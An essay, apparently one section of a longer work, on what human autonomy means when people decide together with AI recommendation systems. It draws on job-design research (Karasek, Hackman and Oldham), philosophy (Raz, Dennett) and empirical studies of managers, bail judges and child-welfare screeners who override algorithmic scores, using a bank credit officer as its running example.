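# Conceptions of Autonomy in Human-AI Decision-Making

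## What autonomy means when a person and a machine decide together

A person is autonomous when she governs her own decisions. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* traces the word "autonomy" to the Greek city's power to make its own laws (*autos*, self, and *nomos*, law), and philosophers later applied it to individuals. Autonomy has become a practical matter at work because so many decisions there are now co-decisions, in which a machine supplies a ranking, score, recommendation or draft and a person has the formal final say. Doctors diagnose patients and recruiters draw up shortlists this way.

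At a bank, a machine recommends approving or refusing each loan application, and a credit officer must sign the decision. She may override the recommendation. When a self-employed upholsterer applies for a loan to buy a van, the machine recommends refusal. The officer reads the file for four minutes and signs the refusal. The bank's records name her as the person who decided, but whether she governed the decision depends on facts that the records leave out, and researchers disagree about which facts those are.

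### Where the machine enters the decision

The recommendation is only the most visible point at which a machine influences a decision. *Dancing with the algorithm* (Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis, 2026), a study of managers at large Italian firms, divides a managerial decision into four phases: framing the problem, evaluating the options, committing to one and enacting it. Slightly finer divisions help in the credit officer's case, because a machine can supply reasons and set a default as well as rank options.

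Framing comes first, usually before the officer starts on an application, when somebody at the bank chooses what the model predicts and which data it uses. If it predicts missed payments, the officer will consider whether the upholsterer will miss payments, and may never ask whether a smaller loan over a longer term would suit him. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, describe a medical example, NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. It uses the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. The system does not process the reason for a purchase, so a doctor who looks only at the output won't learn of an innocent explanation.

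The machine then ranks the options. A low score puts the upholsterer near the bottom of the queue, and the officer opens his file expecting to refuse. Rankings also favour numerical information, as Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis observe, over what a colleague might know about the upholsterer's regular customers. When there are many applications, the ranking can rule out most of them before a person considers them. Buijsman and colleagues discuss a hiring manager who uses software to cut 250 applicants for a junior job to five or six. Even if she chooses carefully among those, she has never considered the other 244 or so.

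Some systems also print reasons, such as a short trading history or a high card balance. The officer can check them, but she can also paste them into the file, which makes the justification on record the machine's. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis call this delegated authorship and connect it with managers' wish to protect their reputations. It is less clear how machine-made reasons affect a person's own sense of deciding. *The Transparency Paradox* reports an experiment in which 557 business students made organisational decisions with AI recommendations, some with detailed rationales and some with hardly any. Students given detailed rationales rated their autonomy slightly lower (3.73 against 3.84, a standardised difference of 0.19), though the effect was reversed among the more intellectually curious. The difference is small, and the ratings measure only how autonomous the students felt. A person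 can feel free while a machine steers her, or feel pressured by a good argument that she would, on reflection, be glad to have heard.

A default determines what happens if the officer does nothing. If the form opens with "refuse" already ticked, and an override requires a written justification and a supervisor's initials, agreeing might take one click and disagreeing a quarter of an hour. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis write of a "performativity of default", by which model outputs become the working standard. Departing from that standard can have far worse consequences than lost time. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises are labelled overprescribers, and may lose their licence or face prosecution. In *The autonomy paradox*, Bader uses the title phrase for the gap between a human's approval and a machine that has already ranked the options, summarised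 the evidence and set the default.

Finally, the machine may carry out the choice by sending the letter. It may also store the refusal in the data for the next version of the model, so that the outcome of one decision helps to frame another. One of the Italian managers was comfortable with this much, saying that the firm delegated operations to AI "but not the logic behind them". Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis worry that automation can handle how a decision happens without anybody passing on the reasons for it.

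They invited 1,256 top managers but obtained only 122 usable sets of written answers, mostly from people with advanced experience of AI. One manager wrote, "AI may offer scenarios, but we frame them". That may be true, but a manager cannot easily report signals that her dashboard never showed her. The answers are therefore better evidence of what managers mean by autonomy than of how much they have. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, distinguishes two worries, that automation removes people from consequential decisions and that it leaves them an illusion of freedom while predetermining their choices. The credit officer is still part of the process, so if she has a problem, it is the illusion of freedom.

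### What the officer's autonomy is not

Engineers also use the term "autonomy" to describe machines. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes it as an agent's ability to operate without human intervention or guidance, and includes a scale that runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) call this functional autonomy and note that even a robot vacuum cleaner has some. On their account, human autonomy also involves self-rule, which includes the ability to weigh reasons, resist an impulse, and ask whether an end is worth pursuing.

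More autonomy for the machine need not mean less for the person. The bank's scoring model ranks low on the engineers' scale of autonomy because it does nothing until someone submits a file, yet a loan officer who signs whatever it recommends has very little control over lending. She might have more control with a far more autonomous system that paid out small loans overnight under a policy she wrote and regularly revised.

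The applicant's autonomy is a separate matter. Buijsman and colleagues point out that most earlier work on AI-supported decisions concerned the people subject to them, such as job candidates and prisoners seeking parole. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which provides a catalogue for assessing AI applications, distinguishes the autonomy of the application, its users and the people it affects. The refusal may ruin the upholsterer's plans, and he may have no way to learn the reasons for it. Both could be true even if the officer had decided alone after a week's thought. Protecting him may mean limiting her choices, for instance with a rule that forbids officers to refuse anyone on a hunch.

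Control over a device is the closest of the three to what the officer needs, so it is the easiest to mistake for autonomy. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) divides constraints on human autonomy into limits on people's rational control over a system and limits on their physical control over it. Rational control requires more than an off switch, since the system must also respond appropriately to people's reasons. But both are kinds of control over the system, whereas the officer's autonomy concerns the loan. She could be free to close the recommendation panel at any time and still sign what it suggests out of habit. Laitinen and Sahlgren make the general point that autonomy is more than negative freedom, the absence of obstacles, because someone with every option open may still choose arbitrarily, on a whim, or in blind deference to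 authority. Conversely, an officer who cannot change the model may still decide for herself how much its score should count.

### Competence and authenticity

Philosophers commonly divide self-government into two conditions, competence and authenticity. Buijsman and colleagues describe competence as the psychological capacities behind practical rationality, including memory, imagination, planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that a person's motives and values be her own, free of distortion or illegitimate outside influence. Subías-Beltrán (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, combines the two conditions as making decisions on one's own while respecting the authenticity of one's motives.

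Buijsman and colleagues apply the pair to the person who decides, one domain at a time. The credit officer might lose autonomy over loans but keep it everywhere else. They don't think every loss is bad. A programmer who writes worse code unaided but better code with an assistant may have nothing to regret. They worry much more about people losing their own judgement or control over their values.

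The argument about competence starts from ordinary tools. A person can see that a shovel is broken. A radiologist who sees that a patient in an MRI scanner has stopped holding his breath pauses the scan because she knows the image will be poor. AI systems seldom give such warnings. The upholsterer's irregular income may be very different from the cases the bank's model learned from, but the refusal will look like any other on the officer's screen. The officer then cannot tell when to rely on the output and when to check it. This judgment is part of metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking. Without it, she may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

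Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when available evidence shows it to be wrong. Some writers use the term more loosely, as when *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) applies it to any human tendency to favour suggestions from computational systems. The narrower sense is more useful for the credit officer, because a high rate of agreement proves little by itself. If she accepts 95 recommendations in 100 and all 95 are sound, she has shown no bias. She shows it when the upholsterer's bank statements are in the file and contradict the score, but do not change her decision. Automation bias also differs from deference, which can be well founded and means adopting another's judgment because it is theirs, rather than deciding on one's own assessment of the case.

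People can also lose competence gradually. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study by Wessel in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. This evidence is self-reported, but the setting is close to the credit officer's. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) identifies a consequence for human oversight, the duty to monitor a system and step in when needed. Overseers stay competent through practice, which they get less of when the machine does the work, so a better system could leave them less able to oversee it.

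Authenticity is harder to test. On older accounts, it depends on whether a person endorses the motives she acts on at the moment of choice. Buijsman and colleagues think this overlooks how she acquired those motives. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about social media with a language model biased for or against it. Participants tended to write what the model favoured and to express the same view when later asked for their own. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it did not. In a study by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased assistant kept making its kind of error without it, though the researchers followed them for only one unaided task. These experiments make it plausible that a loan officer could come to regard irregular income as a mark of unreliable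 character and take that opinion for her own, but they do not show that years of loan recommendations would change what she values.

From this Buijsman and colleagues derive a minimal condition that a change of values can be authentic only if the person is able, in principle, to become aware of it. Otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. The qualifier "in principle" matters because people often absorb values from parents and colleagues without noticing, and a stricter test would leave hardly anyone autonomous. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, whom Noema quotes, called the idea of a self beyond all external influence a "philosophical fantasy". The officer's autonomy therefore depends on whether she could find and judge the influence of the bank's model, not on whether the model has influenced her.

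### One word in the guidelines, several demands

Prunkl divides autonomy differently, into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons are her own, not the product of manipulative or distorting influence. Agency means that she can act on them, which requires meaningful options. This division only partly overlaps with the one between competence and authenticity, because Prunkl treats the loss of competence to decide as a threat to agency, along with lost opportunities, lost freedoms and paternalism. An officer with sound judgement and settled values lacks agency if the software will not accept an approval below a certain score. She lacks authenticity if the software accepts anything she enters but a year of recommendations has distorted her view of the self-employed.

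Prunkl uses the distinction to explain why official documents on AI all defend "human autonomy" but call for different things. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group wants no "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation", which mostly concerns authenticity (coercion fits less well, since it changes a person's options and can leave her reasoning unaffected). The OECD refers to a "capacity for human determination", and a 2018 European statement on "autonomous" systems calls for control over them and knowledge about them. These last two lean towards agency. Other documents, such as the Commission's own White Paper, leave the term undefined. The measures differ too, since protecting people from online manipulation takes quite different rules from giving the passenger of a driverless car authority over it.

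The meaning of autonomy can shift when one body applies another's principle. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes how the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS applies the Expert Group's principle in its assessment catalogue. Assessors first ask what degree of autonomy suits the application's purpose, and then whether the application supports the user adequately and leaves her enough freedom of action. The focus has largely moved from manipulation to room to act. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), presents human oversight as one way to preserve decision-making autonomy, which emphasises having a person present at all. A bank could satisfy both conceptions by giving its credit officer an override button and having her look at every file, even while her values drifted. To detect such drift, Prunkl proposes giving people a chance to reflect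 critically and then asking whether they endorse their decisions, because observing their behaviour is not enough.

### Four candidate requirements

Research traditions differ on what the credit officer needs besides a signature. In research on job design, she needs decision latitude, meaning room to choose what to do and how, including the power to depart from a recommendation. In hierarchical theories of autonomy, associated with Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, she needs reflexivity, meaning that she examines her own reasons, values and reliance on the machine and can revise them. In theories of answerability, which belong to the philosophy of moral responsibility, the decision is hers if she is morally accountable for it. This means she is able and disposed to give her own reasons to those entitled to ask, and is a fit target of praise, blame or a demand to put things right. In a more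 political tradition, concerned with how people deliberate and contest decisions together, she needs to be able to express dissent that can affect the decision or the system. Esade's *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy* is close to this tradition. It warns that people who outsource everyday reasoning to algorithms have less opportunity for dissent.

Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis combine much of this in one definition. They define autonomy as a capacity to interpret and act on knowledge, with responsibility for the consequences, in ways that reflect one's judgement, values and discretion, and they later add justified dissent. A senior manager may well have all of these, but the credit officer can easily have some without the others. If she has an override button but only four minutes per file, she is free to overrule the software but has no time to reflect. If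 the software blocks every approval she tries to enter and she must defend the refusals to angry applicants, the bank is holding her responsible for decisions she could not change.

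## Decision latitude: autonomy as room to choose

The idea that autonomy is room to choose comes from research on job design, which tries to explain why some jobs wear people out and others keep them interested. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, defined decision latitude as a worker's "potential control over his tasks and his conduct during the working day". Because the control need only be potential, a credit officer who agrees with the model all week has lost no latitude if she could have disagreed.

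Karasek measured latitude in two parts. Decision authority is the say a worker has over what happens on the job. Intellectual discretion, which later writers call skill discretion, is how far the work calls for skill, learning and variety. Karasek combined the two because they usually went together (they correlated at 0.48 in his American data). The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) attributes this to modern organisations treating greater knowledge as grounds for greater authority. A job can still demand great skill and leave the worker little say, as Karasek's example of lumber graders shows, but such jobs were relatively rare.

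Scoring models could put more people in the lumber grader's position. A credit officer may need all her training to understand a file even though the software has effectively settled its outcome. Averaging her high skill and low authority on a combined scale would give a middling score for latitude, so it is better to measure the two separately in co-decisions.

### Why researchers valued latitude

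Karasek's main claim was that latitude determines how heavy demands affect people. Demands such as a large workload or conflicting instructions rouse a person to act. Latitude to act lets her deal with the pressure, which otherwise turns into mental strain. In the simplest version of the model, strain equals the amount by which demands exceed latitude. Heavy demands with little latitude make a "high strain" job, while heavy demands with wide latitude make an "active" one, in which Karasek expected people to develop new abilities. Light demands with little latitude make a "passive" job, in which he expected them to become less active and solve fewer problems.

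He tested the model on national surveys of working men in the United States and Sweden. He left women out because housework complicated the relation between their jobs and their mental health. He estimated that 43 per cent of American workers in the top tenth for job strain had relatively severe symptoms of depression, against 17 per cent in the bottom tenth. The Swedish figures were 30 and 11 per cent. Exhaustion followed the same pattern in both countries.

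Karasek had some evidence that his results did not arise simply because unhappy people describe their jobs more gloomily or end up in worse ones. Results were about the same when Swedish experts, rather than the workers, rated how much skill the jobs required. Interviewers had also questioned the same Swedish men in 1968 and 1974, and those whose job strain had increased tended to report more symptoms. Many of their jobs had changed for reasons outside their control, including automation and data processing. The claim that demands and latitude interact is weaker, because Karasek found only moderate evidence that their effect on strain was more than the sum of two separate effects.

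He concluded that employers could reduce strain by giving workers more latitude, without cutting the demands that probably sustain output. That gives a bank a good reason to care about latitude, but the reason doesn't apply to every loss of it. In his data, passive work was associated with dissatisfaction but had no marked relation to strain symptoms. A credit officer with few files and no say in decisions might therefore be healthy, and a bank that cared only about strain would have no reason to change her job.

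Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, were more interested in motivation. They defined autonomy as the "substantial freedom, independence, and discretion" a job gives someone in scheduling the work and choosing procedures. When results depend on her own efforts and decisions, rather than on a manual or the boss's instructions, she feels responsible for them. If she also finds the work meaningful and learns how well she has done it, doing it well becomes rewarding in itself, and she tries to do it again. They summarised the job characteristics behind these feelings in a score:

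*motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback*

Task identity means completing a whole piece of work, and task significance means its effect on other people. Because autonomy multiplies the other factors, a job with almost no autonomy scores low even if the work is varied and important. A scoring model could have the same effect as the manual in their account. If the officer thinks the model made the decision, she may take little pride in a good loan and have little interest in why a bad one failed.

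Hackman and Oldham tested their theory on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations and concluded that the results supported it. They also expected the benefits to depend on "growth need strength", roughly how much a person wants challenge and development at work. That qualification shows how far their concern is from the philosophical one. An officer who doesn't want to grow at work may gain little motivation from latitude, but she would still govern her own decisions if she had it.

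Employers also have reasons to restrict latitude. Ponomareva (2019), writing about company boards, argues that tight control over managers helps contain self-serving behaviour but can stop a firm from using their expertise. In lending, similarly, a rule that prevents an officer from approving her cousin's loan may also prevent her from approving the upholsterer's when his bank statements show relevant information the score left out.

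### Which choices count

Hackman and Oldham's definition covers scheduling and procedure but doesn't mention the decision itself. An officer could arrange her files in any order and check them by any method while the software determined every outcome. In 1985 the psychologist James Breaugh divided autonomy more finely, into autonomy over methods, scheduling and criteria. Autonomy over criteria is a worker's ability to choose or modify the standards by which others judge her performance. Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Humphrey's *Work Design Questionnaire* (2006) kept scheduling and methods but replaced criteria with decision-making. Respondents rate how far they agree, for example, that they can decide the order in which they do things, make many decisions on their own, and choose how to go about the work.

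Decision-making autonomy and autonomy over criteria both matter in a co-decision. The loan officer may have the final say on every loan but work under a standard that counts each override as an error. She then has formal decision-making autonomy but no autonomy over the criteria used to judge her work, which will probably affect how she uses her final say.

These questionnaires ask for general judgements, which a person's mood or satisfaction can influence. Spector's *Factual Autonomy Scale FAS* describes an alternative that asks about facts, such as how often people must ask permission to do something at work. Compared with answers to Hackman and Oldham's more general questions, workers' answers on this scale agreed better with those of their colleagues and supervisors and were less closely tied to job satisfaction. A bank could write similar questions about its software, such as how often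 an officer needs a supervisor's approval to depart from a score.

In research on executives, Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced the concept of "managerial discretion", or latitude of action, in 1987. They thought it depended on a firm's environment, its internal organisation and the manager's characteristics. According to Koberg (2000), they counted actions rather than choices, because some choices "realistically can never get converted into actions". An executive who decides to enter a market has no discretion over it if her firm can't afford to do so. The manager's characteristics matter partly because people differ in how much discretion they perceive. An officer who believes that overrides are forbidden won't make any, even if the rules allow them.

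### Options worth having

Joseph Raz's account of personal autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is the closest philosophical account to decision latitude. Raz thought an autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, by which he meant freedom from coercion and manipulation. He was writing about whole lives rather than jobs, but the conditions of adequate options and independence can also apply to a single kind of decision.

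He illustrated adequacy with two invented cases. In the first, a man has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food to survive but can't climb out or call for help. His only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. In the second, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, so she can never think about anything except escape. Her choices are all momentous, but they all serve the one aim of staying alive. Neither person is autonomous, and more options of the kind they already have wouldn't help.

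Raz cared about the variety of options more than their number. Someone choosing among hundreds of identical houses in identical places has less of a choice than someone deciding between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. A measure of latitude that only counts the options on a screen misses this difference. A loan officer who can set the interest rate to any of forty values, but can't lend to anyone the model rejects, has many options of only one kind.

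The condition of independence is harder to apply at work, where an employer is entitled to settle many things. An openly announced lending policy restricts the officer without manipulating her. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* sets a broader condition called substantive independence, which requires that a person's social and relational circumstances support her. On that view, the bank could reduce the officer's autonomy without intending to, for instance if she knew her colleagues would treat any override as disloyal.

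### Two officers

Two of the credit officer's colleagues show how these measures can give different results. The first awards loans from a small fund for new businesses. Software cuts 200 applications to eight, and she picks any three by whatever method she likes. She never sees the other 192, including the upholsterer's. The second officer sees every application, including the upholsterer's, and can override any recommendation with a click and no explanation, but a new file opens every ninety seconds.

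The officer with the shortlist would score very well on most questionnaires, because she schedules her own work, chooses her methods and makes the final decision without asking anyone's permission. She has less latitude under Hambrick and Finkelstein's concept, because she cannot lend to the upholsterer. How much she has lost depends on who the 192 removed applicants are, though her questionnaire answers would be the same whoever they were. If they are mostly duplicates and incomplete forms, the software has saved her a week of tedious work. If it has removed everyone with an irregular income, she has lost a whole class of borrowers, and her options are much poorer by Raz's standard even though eight applicants remain.

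Karasek's scale works less well for the officer who has ninety seconds. His American survey counted "not enough time" and "no time to finish" as demands, which he kept separate from latitude. She has wide formal powers and heavy demands, so he would have to call her job active, the kind in which people are supposed to develop new abilities. This seems wrong for someone who can't get through three months of bank statements before the next file appears. Karasek's paper suggests a remedy by listing "time pacing" and "decision resources" among the aspects of latitude that future research should measure separately. If those count, her latitude is low and her job is high-strain.

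With ninety seconds, the officer can still override the recommendation whenever she likes, even at random, but she does not have time to find a reason to. Hambrick and Finkelstein worried about the reverse problem, choices that people could never act on. The officer's predicament is milder than that of Raz's hunted woman but fairly similar, because one pressing aim, keeping up with the queue, leaves her no attention for anything else.

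The two officers also need different things from the bank. The first needs access to the excluded applications and a way to restore them. The second needs fewer files, or permission to hold one back. A more prominent override button wouldn't help either, since the first has no recommendation to override and the second already has the button.

### When fewer options give more control

An officer with 200 applications and one day to read them might welcome a shortlist, even though a wider range of options has so far looked like an advantage. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* (Catena, Tummolini and Santucci, 2025) explains how the same kind of software can help or hinder her, starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's conception of autonomy as self-control.

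Dennett borrowed the idea of a degree of freedom from engineering, where it means an independent way in which a system can move. *Autonomy, Freedom and Control*, an essay that draws on his work, gives the example of a robot arm with five degrees of freedom. The arm turns at its base, bends at three joints, and opens and closes a pincer. Each degree of freedom is also one more thing to control. A loose joint lets the arm move in more ways than a clamped one, but it may make the arm worse at picking up a cup. An operator may therefore gain control by clamping a joint, if she can release it again.

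Catena and her co-authors argue that recommender systems, which select and rank items for users, can increase users' self-control in making decisions by filtering information. They argue that these systems can also control users remotely and restrict their degrees of freedom.

The officer's 200 applications illustrate both roles. Without any filter, she might read the first thirty and choose from those, so her choice would depend largely on the order in which the applications arrived. Suppose she instead tells the software to show her every sole trader with two years of accounts and an order book, and it returns eight names. She now has fewer options and more control over where the money goes. If the bank's supplier had installed a filter that she couldn't see or change, it might have returned the same eight names. She would then have had the same number of options, but she couldn't have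 got a different list if she had wanted one.

The phrase "remote control" fits some filters better than others. On Dennett's account, a controller is someone who can put a thing into whichever of its normal states they want. A supplier that adjusted the filter to favour its own business partners would be controlling part of the officer's lending from a distance. But a filter trained on old loan records may exclude the upholsterer without anybody wanting it to. Such a filter restricts the officer's options without anyone controlling her, so it would be a mistake to look for a culprit. She still loses the same options, so the argument about self-control is more useful here than the argument about manipulation.

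### Measuring control over the framing

The usual objection to defining autonomy as latitude is that this definition counts a person's options and ignores how she came to have them. *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing* argues that autonomy "has never simply meant 'having options'". It describes a growing gap between how autonomous people feel when a system offers them personalised choices and how much control they have over how their preferences form.

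A defender of latitude can reply that this is an objection to crude measures, since room to choose need not be limited to the last step of a decision. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, lists the "capacity to deviate from algorithmic recommendations" as a sign of autonomy, alongside decision latitude and freedom over scheduling. Breaugh's criteria autonomy and the "organizational policy influence" on Karasek's list extend further back, to the standards and policies behind a decision. Bader wants firms to record what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, which would provide some of the information a less crude measure needs. A questionnaire for the bank could cover whether an officer can see the applications that the software removed and put one back, how long an override takes compared with an agreement, and whether she has ever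 got the bank to reconsider what its model predicts.

These questions would have to be factual, like those in Spector's scale, and the bank would have to check some of the answers against its own records.

The richer measure handles the case of the officer with the shortlist well, but it creates a problem for the bank. If each officer could choose what the model predicts, two applicants with identical accounts might get different answers depending on who opened their files. Officers might instead share control of the framing, for example by reviewing the filter together twice a year. Each officer would then influence the framing without being able to set it alone.

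Even this measure does not account for the officer's own preferences. Putting the upholsterer back on the list achieves little if she has learned from a year of recommendations to pass over people like him. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* addresses this by also requiring procedural independence, which covers the familiar conditions of competence and authenticity. Someone who defines autonomy as latitude could call her changed preferences a separate problem, but would then have to accept that she can have all the latitude she needs and still not govern her decisions.

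### What happens to job autonomy under algorithmic management

Research that measures job autonomy has concentrated on algorithmic management, in which software takes over managerial tasks such as assigning, supervising and evaluating work. The bank's queue, which opens a file every ninety seconds, is an example, and a dashboard that ranked officers by how often they overrode the scoring model would be another. The scoring model itself is not, because it assesses applicants.

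In *Algorithmic Management and Wellbeing at Work*, Liu (2024) studied conventional workplaces rather than the gig platforms where algorithmic management began. One part measured engagement at work, using a survey and an experiment in which participants responded to short written scenarios. Another examined whether fair treatment and employees' own initiative changed the relation between algorithmic management and job autonomy. Liu found that algorithmic management could sustain engagement and autonomy under certain conditions, such as a close relationship with one's manager or a fairly designed system, but rarely improved either. The rarity of improvement is more telling because Liu had set out to challenge the pessimistic view of these systems.

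Konjen is more pessimistic, arguing that such systems risk eroding autonomy by moving decisions about tasks, performance and rewards from people to software. The paper synthesizes theory and earlier research, with Uber as its main example, and contains no new data. It gives reasons to expect a loss of autonomy but can't show how large the loss is in an office like the credit officer's.

Relying on workers' reports is also a problem, because a fair system might keep their ratings of autonomy steady while the software took over more decisions. People who feel well treated may not notice, or mind, that they have less to decide. Karasek could compare Swedish workers' accounts of their jobs with expert ratings of the education each occupation required, and the two agreed fairly well. A researcher checking the account of the officer with the shortlist would need to see the 192 applications the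 software removed.

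## What people do with the power to override a machine

Suppose a bank gives its credit officer the power and time to override a machine's yes-or-no loan recommendations. Her overrides improve the bank's lending only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. When she and the machine disagree, exactly one of them is right, so each override either corrects an error or replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

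Suppose a machine makes recommendations on 1,000 loans and gets 900 right. If the loan officer overrides 100 recommendations, the accuracy of the final decisions depends on how many of those 100 were wrong.

| Errors corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 820 |
| 30 | 70 | 860 |
| 50 | 50 | 900 |
| 60 | 40 | 920 |

An officer who picked her 100 cases at random would hit about ten errors, because the machine errs on one loan in ten. An officer who hits 30 is three times better than chance at spotting errors, but she still leaves the bank with 40 fewer correct decisions. Her overrides help only if the machine's error rate in the cases she picks is more than five times its average. The more accurate the machine, the higher this multiple has to be. If the machine were right about 980 of 1,000 loans, the error rate in her chosen cases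 would have to be more than 25 times the average.

The sum treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are in lending. If a repaid loan earns the bank £1,000 and a default costs it £9,000, a loan is worth making only when the chance of default is below 10 per cent. The officer should override an approval if she puts the chance of default at 20 per cent, even though the applicant will probably repay. She should override a refusal only if she is more than 90 per cent sure the applicant will repay. The bank will also struggle to check her record, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

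None of this settles whether the bank owes her the power to override. Most of us think people are entitled to run their own affairs badly, so someone could be owed that power even if it makes their decisions worse. Studies of overrides mostly measure whether the power improves decisions, but it is easy to read them as also showing whether it is owed.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they preferred. Workers spent their first weeks in paid training and the median worker left after 99 days, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. By that standard the test was useful, because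 workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25 per cent longer.

The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went without a job, in data covering 445 managers and 91,000 hires. Exceptions are hard to avoid in some pools, so the researchers expressed each manager's exceptions as a share of the most she could have made. This share averaged 22 per cent. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, her hires stayed in the job for about 6 per cent less time, even compared with those of managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

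One weakness is that the data recorded hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would look as if she had overruled the test. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely to have happened. Some managers also passed over green or yellow applicants for a red one, then hired them from the same pool in a later month. These later hires stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red applicants hired first. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that managers were giving up length of service for productivity, although only six firms supplied figures on output.

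In these results, managers who often overruled the test did worse than those who seldom did, but many individual exceptions may still have been sound. The jobs were also simple, and the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. A manager's own impressions might be worth more in skilled work.

Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers. This gives the firm a self-interested reason to be careful. But if the gain from better hires outweighed the loss of morale, the firm would have no reason left to allow exceptions, unless it owed managers some discretion on other grounds.

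### Judges who overrule a risk score

The most detailed study of overrides concerns bail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A journal published the study in 2025, but the cases date from October 2016 to March 2020 and the algorithm was a simple points system. It scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

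A judge might override because she is more lenient than the people who designed the algorithm, which is not an error of prediction. To set such preferences aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own rate of release:

*effect of a judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the defendants she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had chosen the same number to release*

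If she ranks people as the algorithm does and only prefers to release more of them, the difference is zero. A positive difference means she picked worse than the algorithm would have.

The second rate is hard to measure because some defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail and could not miss a court date. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so all the judges faced similar defendants. When a judge released nearly everyone with a low score, the records showed how such people behave when released. The researchers therefore used the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released all the low-scoring defendants.

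On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, 10 per cent of judges did better than it and 90 per cent did worse. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done better by tossing a coin.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. The difference seems to lie in how they handled information outside that data. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

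It is hard to argue that the 90 per cent of judges were owed this freedom to override for their own sake. When a judge overrides badly, a harmless person goes to jail or a dangerous one goes free, and most of the harm falls on other people. A defendant may have a right to have a person decide his case, but that right wouldn't depend on the judge's interest in governing her own decisions.

### Screeners with a faulty score

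Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better, though in easier circumstances. They decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In 2016 the county began showing them a model's score, from 1 to 20, for a child's risk of removal from home. If the score was 18 or more, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. A technical fault then fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

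De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the scores that the workers should have seen in 11,802 cases (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. They evidently noticed risks that the faulty scores did not reflect.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked as mandatory and 57 per cent of those the fault had marked by mistake. They therefore overrode mistaken marks more often than marks in general, but still went along with most of them. In a follow-up that accounted for the type of allegation and the individual worker, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) confirmed the general result and found a slight automation bias in the marked cases. They also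 noted that the fault didn't affect cases at random, so workers may have responded to other differences between the cases.

The contrast with the bail judges is smaller than it looks, because the judges were trying to improve on a working model, while the hotline workers in Allegheny County were catching malfunctions. An "error" there meant a score that differed from the one the model would have given if it had worked properly. The workers could also check the county's records, which still held the correct information, and they had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after such a tool is introduced would do as well. A newly hired credit officer who sees only the bank's summary of a file would have neither advantage.

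De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should give people the autonomy to contradict the machine, because people catch some of its errors. If the county fixed the fault and built a model that outperformed its workers on every kind of case, this argument would no longer support letting workers override it, and anyone who still thought they should be able to would need a different argument.

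### Experiments that combine people and AI

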